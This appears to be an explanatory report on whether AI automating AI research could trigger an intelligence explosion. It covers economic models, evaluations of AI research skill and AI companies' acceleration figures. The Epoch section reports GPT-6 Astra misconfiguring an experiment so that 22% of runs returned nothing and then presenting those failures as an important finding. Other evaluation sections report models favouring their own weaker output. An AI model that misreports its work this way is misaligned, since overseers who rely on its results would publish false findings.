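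An intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AIs need less and less computing power for the tasks they can do, but people still have to do the rest, and those tasks increasingly limit research output. In Tadepalli's baseline case, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about sixfold if AI can do half of all tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do nine-tenths. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the AI workforce does not grow.

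Each requirement has its own returns, and both have to be above 1. Efficiency returns are the yearly growth in efficiency divided by the yearly growth in research labour:

r_E = g_ν ÷ g_R

This is r again, applied mainly to the cost of running AI, where earlier estimates used the cost of training it.

Capability returns are harder to measure, because no one has a list of all AI research tasks and which of them are automated. Tadepalli estimates them from the time horizon, the length of task in skilled human working time that an AI completes half the time. As the horizon lengthens, AI can do a larger share of the work. The formula is:

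r_C = (k × s × g_h) ÷ ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The numerator is how fast better software shrinks the share of work that only people can do. It multiplies the growth of the time horizon, g_h, by the fraction of that growth due to software, s, and by k, which describes how quickly the amount of work decreases as tasks get longer. The denominator is the growth in research labour, reduced by an amount that depends on σ, which measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for less work on others.

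| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency, g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth in research labour, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth in time horizon, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Thinning-out of longer tasks, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The growth rates are natural logarithms, so efficiency growth of 0.92 is about 2.5-fold a year, labour growth of 0.86 is about 2.4-fold, and horizon growth of 1.93 is nearly sevenfold. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

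The efficiency returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the twofold gain needed to keep up the pace. The capability returns are much higher, at 3.45. On these figures, AI is learning to do new research tasks easily fast enough for an explosion, but its efficiency is improving only just fast enough.

Both results depend on little data. The value of k comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task over one hour gives 0.52, which would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. The efficiency figure is an average of four estimates that disagree widely. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17 from a study of the prices of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Two others, based on training language models and image classifiers, are 0.99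 and 0.92. The last is only 0.09 because it counts only improvements that work equally well on machines of any size. If that is the right figure for a world with a fixed stock of chips, the efficiency returns are about 0.1 and no explosion happens. If it should be left out of the average, they are about 1.26.

To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs for each at random from ranges like those in the table. The efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of the simulations, the capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%.

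The 49% is the share of simulations that passed the test, given ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. It isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, and Tadepalli doesn't present it that way. Different reasonable ranges would give a different share. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth passed, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The calculation also assumes that the model is correct, although the model leaves out two factors. Including the chips needed for experiments would make an explosion less likely, while including AIs with much better research judgment than any person could make one more likely. The model also never allows AI to take over every task, so its results don't show what full automation would do.

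A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations. If the model is roughly right, a better measurement of how fast AI is getting cheaper to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the test is passed, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

### Why falling prices overstate efficiency

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Using the natural logarithm of 13, which is 2.56, as the growth in efficiency would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 3 and make an explosion look very likely.

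But that would be a mistake, because prices fall for reasons other than better software. Each year, chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar as the year before, and sellers cut their profit margins. Developers can also use more computing to train a small model, sometimes on the outputs of a larger one, so that it matches an older model at a much lower running cost. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in running costs takes between ten and a hundred times as much computing for training. With a fixed stock of chips, a company could not keep cutting running costs this way.

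Adjusted for hardware, the cost of running the open-weight models in Tadepalli's main source fell about threefold each year. That is far below 13-fold, but the estimate covers only a few models over a year and a half, and even this figure may include some savings achieved through extra training.

### Chips for experiments

If twenty million AI systems were doing research on today's chips, they might have many more ideas than they could test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of computing: running experiments, running AI researchers and training new models. A shortage of computing for any of these can weaken the loop in which AI improves AI.

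A shortage of experiments would matter less if more thought could replace them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. A company that shifts its spending heavily towards whichever input gets cheaper can probably replace one with the other, while a company that uses them in nearly fixed proportions probably needs both. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra AI labour can make up for scarce chips. If it is below 1, scarce chips hold research back, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

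The estimates used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Counting all research computing gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing of 2.58, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion. Counting only how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gave −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

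The disagreement depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments of today's size, but this doesn't help if each experiment has to match the newest model in size. Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle this because they had no records of research computing for most years. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This also assumes that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed, and they warn that the −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result.

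Small experiments might substitute for some large ones. Researchers already predict how large models will perform from the results of much smaller ones, and a huge AI workforce could work on improving these predictions. Ho and Whitfill propose testing how computing power affects research progress by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they discover.

Even if computing is a bottleneck, it might allow a large speed-up first. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula in which labour and computing are complements. In this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. A decade of progress at today's pace would then take about four months.

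### Data and training time

AI also needs data to learn from, and Chan and colleagues report that from 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies have partly overcome this shortage in mathematics and programming, where models can train on their own attempts after these are checked for correctness. The same method partly suits AI research, so an AI could become much better at AI research without improving as much at biology.

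Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if most past software progress turned out to come from better data. They add that this wouldn't rule one out, because AI might also improve data by filtering it or writing new training problems.

Training a leading model is also slow and can take three months or more. In the worked example with r = 1.26, the fourth doubling of software takes less than three months, so software would soon be doubling faster than anyone could train a new model from scratch. Developers can partly avoid this delay by giving a finished model further training instead of starting again, and more efficient software shortens the run needed to reach a given level. A single run could also incorporate several doublings. This would keep progress fast, but the improved model would arrive later than the smooth equation predicts, and so would its help with the next one.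 No one has direct evidence of how much time these methods could save.

### Working in parallel

Some research has to happen in order, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. The Jones model allows for duplicated effort through λ, but it doesn't limit how much a large enough workforce can do at once, so in the model infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes.

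In a July 2026 paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the economist Phil Trammell replaced this with a model in which the current level of technology limits how much progress extra researchers can make, however many there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the consequence for estimates of r. The usual model predicts an explosion if software has improved faster than research effort has grown. In Trammell's model, the prediction also depends on how strongly parallel work is limited, which past growth rates don't reveal.

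The past is a poor guide here because research workforces have never grown nearly as fast as they could under full automation, which could multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold almost overnight. Economists developed the Jones model for economies in which that number grew by a few per cent a year. Copies of one AI model share the same training and can exchange results instantly, so teams of them might divide and combine their work much better than people do, though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

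### Tasks that resist automation

Tadepalli's capability requirement suggests that a few tasks AI can't yet do need not stop an explosion, as long as their share keeps shrinking fast enough. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled an economy in which AI speeds up research on both software and hardware. They also found that automation could in principle lead to explosive growth while people still did some tasks, provided that it advanced quickly enough in both areas. Because their model lets hardware improve, it describes a broader and probably slower process than a software intelligence explosion.

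Neither model identifies the tasks that will be hardest. If the last few per cent of AI research consists of choosing which questions are worth asking, and AI makes little progress on that, then the smooth decline in human work that Tadepalli assumes would stop early. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow the rest.

### What software quality measures

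When r is above 1, A accelerates, and in most of these models A is computing efficiency. If A rises a thousandfold, the same chips can run a thousand times as many copies of an AI researcher, though the copies need not be more intelligent than the original. Ord calls this a labour explosion and considers it a lower bound on what might happen, since AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill point out that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably change very little.

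Alternatively, A can stand for the efficiency of training, so that a higher A means a more capable AI from the same chips. The modeller must then decide how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to A, and admit that the assumption is questionable. The models may understate the effect of raising A, because a single brilliant researcher may make discoveries that any number of mediocre ones would miss. They may also overstate it, because each thousandfold gain in efficiency may add only a little ability.

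A measure can even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, that time becomes infinite, but the only change is that its success rate has reached 100%. The system might still be unable to learn from a new situation or do anything outside that kind of task, and another system might solve far harder problems. None of these equations has a variable for the breadth of ability that superintelligence requires.

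## Tests of AI systems on AI research

The models of self-improving AI lack data on which parts of AI research will be hardest to automate. Several groups have begun to collect this data by giving AI systems research tasks and comparing their results with people's. Part of the work is engineering, which includes writing code, fixing it and running experiments. The rest is what researchers call taste, or deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. AI does well in tests where people have already chosen the problem and the measure of success, but much worse where it has to choose them itself.

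### Designing experiments for a fixed goal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI designs experiments once someone has set the goal. They wrote eight AI research tasks and keep them secret so that no model can learn the answers in training. In an example task that they wrote but did not use, the AI must select the best 500 million tokens of training text from about five billion, taken from raw web pages in nine languages. The score depends on how well a small model trained on the selection predicts good writing in all nine languages.

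To separate taste from coding skill, the AI under test only describes its experiments in words. A second AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and assigned at least two to each task. The experts used the same coding AI, and each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard.

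A model's multiplier is the computing time the best expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs, so it is 2 if the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier matters for the chip shortage discussed in the last section because a researcher who needs half as much computing time per discovery can make twice as many discoveries with the same chips.

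Since December 2025 the best multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results, relative to the experts' results, has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold because scores tend to rise slowly late in an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining a few per cent, a model that is slightly better throughout can reach the expert's final score in half the time. So models are reaching expert results much sooner, but the quality of their results is not doubling every three months.

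More thinking may also replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, its efficiency rose 1.38-fold and it cost 53% more to run, though the margin of error includes no gain in efficiency. Models are also getting better at predicting experimental results. The best have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

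These tasks were much tidier than the work of a leading AI company. Each used one chip, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. To see how much the tidiness helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, and the comparison disadvantages the models because the experts knew how their work would be scored. The experts also had to design their experiments without AI help, so an AI that beats them may still add little to the work of an expert who already uses AI.

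Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 AI submissions, and none contained a truly new component. The human experts' submissions didn't either. Of those, 20% followed standard recipes, 72% combined published methods and 8% altered one. The tasks reward skilful use of known methods, so they can't show whether AI is able to invent new ones.

The models were worse than the strongest experts at judging their own results. Those experts first measured how much the score varied between repeats of the same run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment, which makes it easy to mistake random variation for improvement.

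### Answering an open question

In most research, nobody supplies a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. One question was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data fed to a model have changed in kind. An AI agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

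The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, a separate budget for chips, and full web access. The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and they needed a person's help with only one technical problem, a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction on this point had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers also found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and close to their own early ones.

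The agents did worse when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours on the basis of small tests and tried no new ones in its remaining 110 hours. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

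Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them among dozens of minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside AI reviewer was more lenient than the rest, and both agents gave its praise too much weight.

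Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the team, including Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they point out. The rules also required each agent to hand in a paper, which may have pushed it towards writing up a failure. More seriously, no person attempted the questions under the same limits. The original authors had months, and a good researcher with six days might have failed too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the graders objected to poor choices rather than too few experiments, and that the agents left resources unused. That is a good answer to the complaint about time, but we still don't know how a person would have scored.

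They also repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own agent software. This agent found a real-world dataset, whereas the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial changes to the data. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before settling on an idea to test properly, and made no new contribution.

These results seem hard to reconcile with those from TasteVal, and differences in model strength can't fully explain the discrepancy. Opus 4.8 failed both shadow evaluations but had a TasteVal multiplier of 0.84, close to the best human attempts. It was nearly as efficient as a leading expert when it had a score to improve, but produced unpublishable work when it had to decide what a good answer would look like.

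### Passing peer review

An AI-written paper had already passed peer review by then, which seems to contradict the shadow evaluations. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, checks whether they are new, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025, with the organisers' permission, Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and Lu and colleagues then withdrew it as planned.

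However, the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, about two of three typical papers would have been accepted, compared with one of the AI's three. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they didn't edit the papers. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

Peer review is a noisy measure. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were run again. An AI company could exploit this by submitting many papers and reporting only the acceptances. Lu and colleagues avoided that by stating how many they submitted. Their one acceptance showed in 2025 that an AI could carry a modest project from idea to finished paper, but it is little evidence of reliable research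 ability. The shadow evaluations set a higher standard, and their graders knew the question thoroughly.

### A research organisation's own work

In a third approach, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The test had 11 tasks in areas including research design, short reports, data tools and graphics. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and roughly what a new employee would be told, and had one attempt at each task without help.

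In the October round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the remaining standards may be the hardest to meet. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person who checked the work and missed the mistake would publish a false result.

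Newer models did better in November, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. This gap is a good reason not to infer research ability from benchmarks alone. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a problem for any plan to have AI check AI research.

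Epoch wrote the tasks and set the standard itself, and 11 tasks at one organisation may not represent research elsewhere. Graphic design, for example, has little to do with an intelligence explosion. But the test covers parts of the job that more neatly defined tests leave out, and AI can already do more of that job than before. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

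Choosing between research ideas is harder to test, because it may take years to learn which idea was better. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, instead compared models' choices with those of experienced researchers, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which the researchers had strong views about which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the paper's estimate for another expert is 77%. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The researchers had also discussed their disagreements before settling on their answers, which the models could not do. And an AI that disagrees with experts might occasionally be right. Chan and colleagues cite other work in which AI was better than people, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

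### Feeling faster and being faster

Most researchers now work with AI rather than compete against it, so how much it speeds them up also matters. Their own estimates are the easiest evidence to collect but can be badly wrong. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found this in a trial it ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

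People can make this mistake because nobody does the same task twice from a fresh start, so a programmer never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Work that takes less effort can also feel quicker. Someone who watches an AI write a page of code in seconds may remember that better than the half hour spent correcting it.

The slowdown result is now out of date, since the trial used AI from early 2025. METR began a larger trial that August, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time taken by 18% for the ten programmers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for the newcomers. Both margins of error include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with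 AI but 20 by hand.

Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time on three of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves her 15% of her time. But if she keeps those three out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the trial will show no saving. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some programmers from taking part, and those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

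*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests the programmers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much. But the reanalysis can't correct for the tasks they never submitted. Nobody has published a trial of this kind with the much stronger agents of late 2026, and it may no longer be possible to find enough programmers willing to take part.

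### Whether the gap blocks automation or delays it

AI does best on research tasks where it can try something, see a score within minutes and try again, as it can in mathematics with a proof checker. It gets no such score when judging whether a question is worth studying or whether a surprising number comes from a fault in the set-up.

The gap could plausibly last a long time. Developers need examples of good judgment to train on, and even experts who have talked through their differences agree on only about three-quarters of research proposals. AI reviewers might fill in for the experts, since they rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether those reviewers would recognise a good one. Jaffe and Sherburn's calculations also suggest that partly closing the gap may not be enough to sustain the feedback loop. If a third of research spending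 still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only on the more favourable estimates of how much progress speeds up when researchers are better, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the spending.

The case for expecting only a delay rests on how quickly the results have changed. Opus 5.5's multiplier is nearly three times that of Opus 4.8, the model that failed the shadow evaluations. Hiding the score in TasteVal roughly halved the multiplier for both an older and a newer model. If that pattern held, the lack of a score would set AI back by one doubling, or about three months at the recent pace. AI also wouldn't have to choose every question, since a few hundred people could set the direction while AI did the rest. Kirgis and colleagues admit that no one knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement of a known score.

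The evidence favours a delay, but not necessarily one of a few months. In the TasteVal tasks with a hidden score, a person had already chosen a worthwhile problem with a definite answer, so the results are weak evidence of how fast AI is learning to choose problems. Forecasts can depend heavily on that speed. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the share of simulations in which better research taste alone made progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. This assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at designing experiments, but they measured only experiment design.

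Repeating the shadow evaluations with newer models would be the most direct check, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to do so with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. They left Fable 5 out of the original tests because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Even these new tests could therefore underestimate the AI available to Anthropic's own researchers, since outsiders can test only the public version.

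## Records from inside AI companies

AI companies can observe things that outside testers can't, such as how their own researchers use AI each day and how much each unreleased model improves on the last. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all disclosed figures of this kind in 2026. The figures cover four different quantities, which people often confuse:

- the share of code that AI writes
- the share of research tasks that AI completes with little help
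- how much more the staff get done with AI
- how fast the company's models are improving

The first two measure automation, which can increase a lot without producing much acceleration. An intelligence explosion requires acceleration, and only the last measures that.

### How 80% of the code can add a fifth to the pace

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends half of them writing code. AI then takes over 80% of the coding, but she has to check what it writes.

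| Work | Hours before | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code by hand | 20 | 4 |
| Checking the AI's code | 0 | 4 |
| Everything else | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 28 |

She now does a 40-hour week's work in 28 hours, so she gets 40 ÷ 28, or 1.43, times as much done. But the company's research also depends on chips for experiments, and AI hasn't increased its supply of them. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is labour to the power 0.55 times computing to the power 0.45. With the same chips, research speeds up by a factor of 1.43^0.55, or 1.22, even though AI writes 80% of the code.

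The hours are invented and the exponents are a guess. With these numbers, if AI wrote all her code instantly and nobody had to check it, her output would only double, and the formula would give a pace 46% faster. For a larger gain, AI would have to help with the other half of her week.

### Code and tasks

In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company approved in May. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The count covers lines that went into production and is probably a little low, because the company can't trace the origin of every line. It is solid evidence about who writes the code, but it gives a line of a routine test the same weight as a line of a new training method.

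*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, September 2026) estimates how much of Anthropic's research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision. The estimate uses 378 categories of task, which can include work that produces no code. Chan and colleagues cite the result, a rise from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Any such share depends on the weight each category gets. If AI handles many small categories and people spend most of their hours on a few large ones, counting every category equally would exaggerate how much work AI has taken over.

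Even if the 26% figure is accurate, the need for human labour would still tightly limit research output. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where α is the share of tasks AI can do. With α at 0.26 and his baseline σ of 0.61, the limit is about 2.2. AI may be able to do more tasks than it completes at Anthropic today, which would raise the limit. The share it completes rose by 25 percentage points in five months, which is very fast, and that speed matters more than the current level.

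Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The remaining 12% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because Google DeepMind counted code changes and Anthropic counted research and development work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mostly measures how much the company's researchers use AI. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. An agent may get far more done in a workday than a person, or may spend it failing repeatedly to fix the same bug, so the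 ratio doesn't show how much labour the agents added.

Its data on results are more useful. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. This fits the earlier tests, in which AI did much better once someone had chosen the problem.

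### What the staff get done

In the second quarter of 2026, engineers at Anthropic each merged eight times as much code a day as they had before AI agents. This is Anthropic's most quoted productivity figure, but the company says it almost certainly overstates the gain. Anthropic polled 130 research employees in March, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. In a survey from late 2025, staff reported a gain of only 50%, and most said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

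Part of the rise is probably real, given how much the models improved in those months, but such survey answers are unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey it relied on was weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. In METR's own survey (2026), people reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial in which programmers thought they were working faster when they were actually slower.

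The value of work can rise less than its speed because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic probably would not have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so it didn't gain four years of research.

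Kwa tried to work out the productivity gain from the code itself. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, a standard economic formula makes their total output 8^0.5, or 2.8 times, what it was. Surprisingly, the answer hardly depends on how well code can stand in for other work:

- If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, people would only write eight times as much if AI had made coding enormously faster. That would free a lot of time for other work.
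- If extra code is a good substitute for other work, people would shift their hours into coding, and a smaller speed-up would explain the same eightfold rise.

The productivity gain stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. This estimate assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, though Kwa admits that some may write code with AI because it is fun. It also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's trial from early 2025, programmers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the middle of that range, real output rose 4.4-fold and the productivity gain is about 2.1.

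Greenblatt's formula converts a 2.8-fold productivity gain into research about 1.8 times as fast, and a 2.1-fold gain into research about 1.5 times as fast. Some dispute this kind of conversion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, or about a fortyfold gain. The essay puts the requirement at about fivefold, so a fourfold gain among Anthropic's staff would be most of the way there.

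### The pace at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic said its acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. In its public risk report that August, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

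METR then made the most thorough outside check so far. For eleven weeks ending in late October, its staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on model performance, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

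Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would have exaggerated the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

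Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused the speed-up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers started to train models to reason step by step. This new training method produced the increase when AI was doing little of the research. METR is confident that faster growth in computing doesn't explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Kwa's calculation from lines of code gives the same figure, but both estimates are so uncertain that the match is partly luck.

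Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

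Public research shows less sign of a change. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration by August in the overall public record of algorithmic optimisation, the search for faster ways to carry out a computation. METR calls this somewhat puzzling, since AI companies have announced many such improvements of their own. The companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, or the ones they announce may be small compared with what people were already finding.

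### Two accounts from Google

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. Decrypt reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing and organisational investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited self-improvement with speeding up the release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

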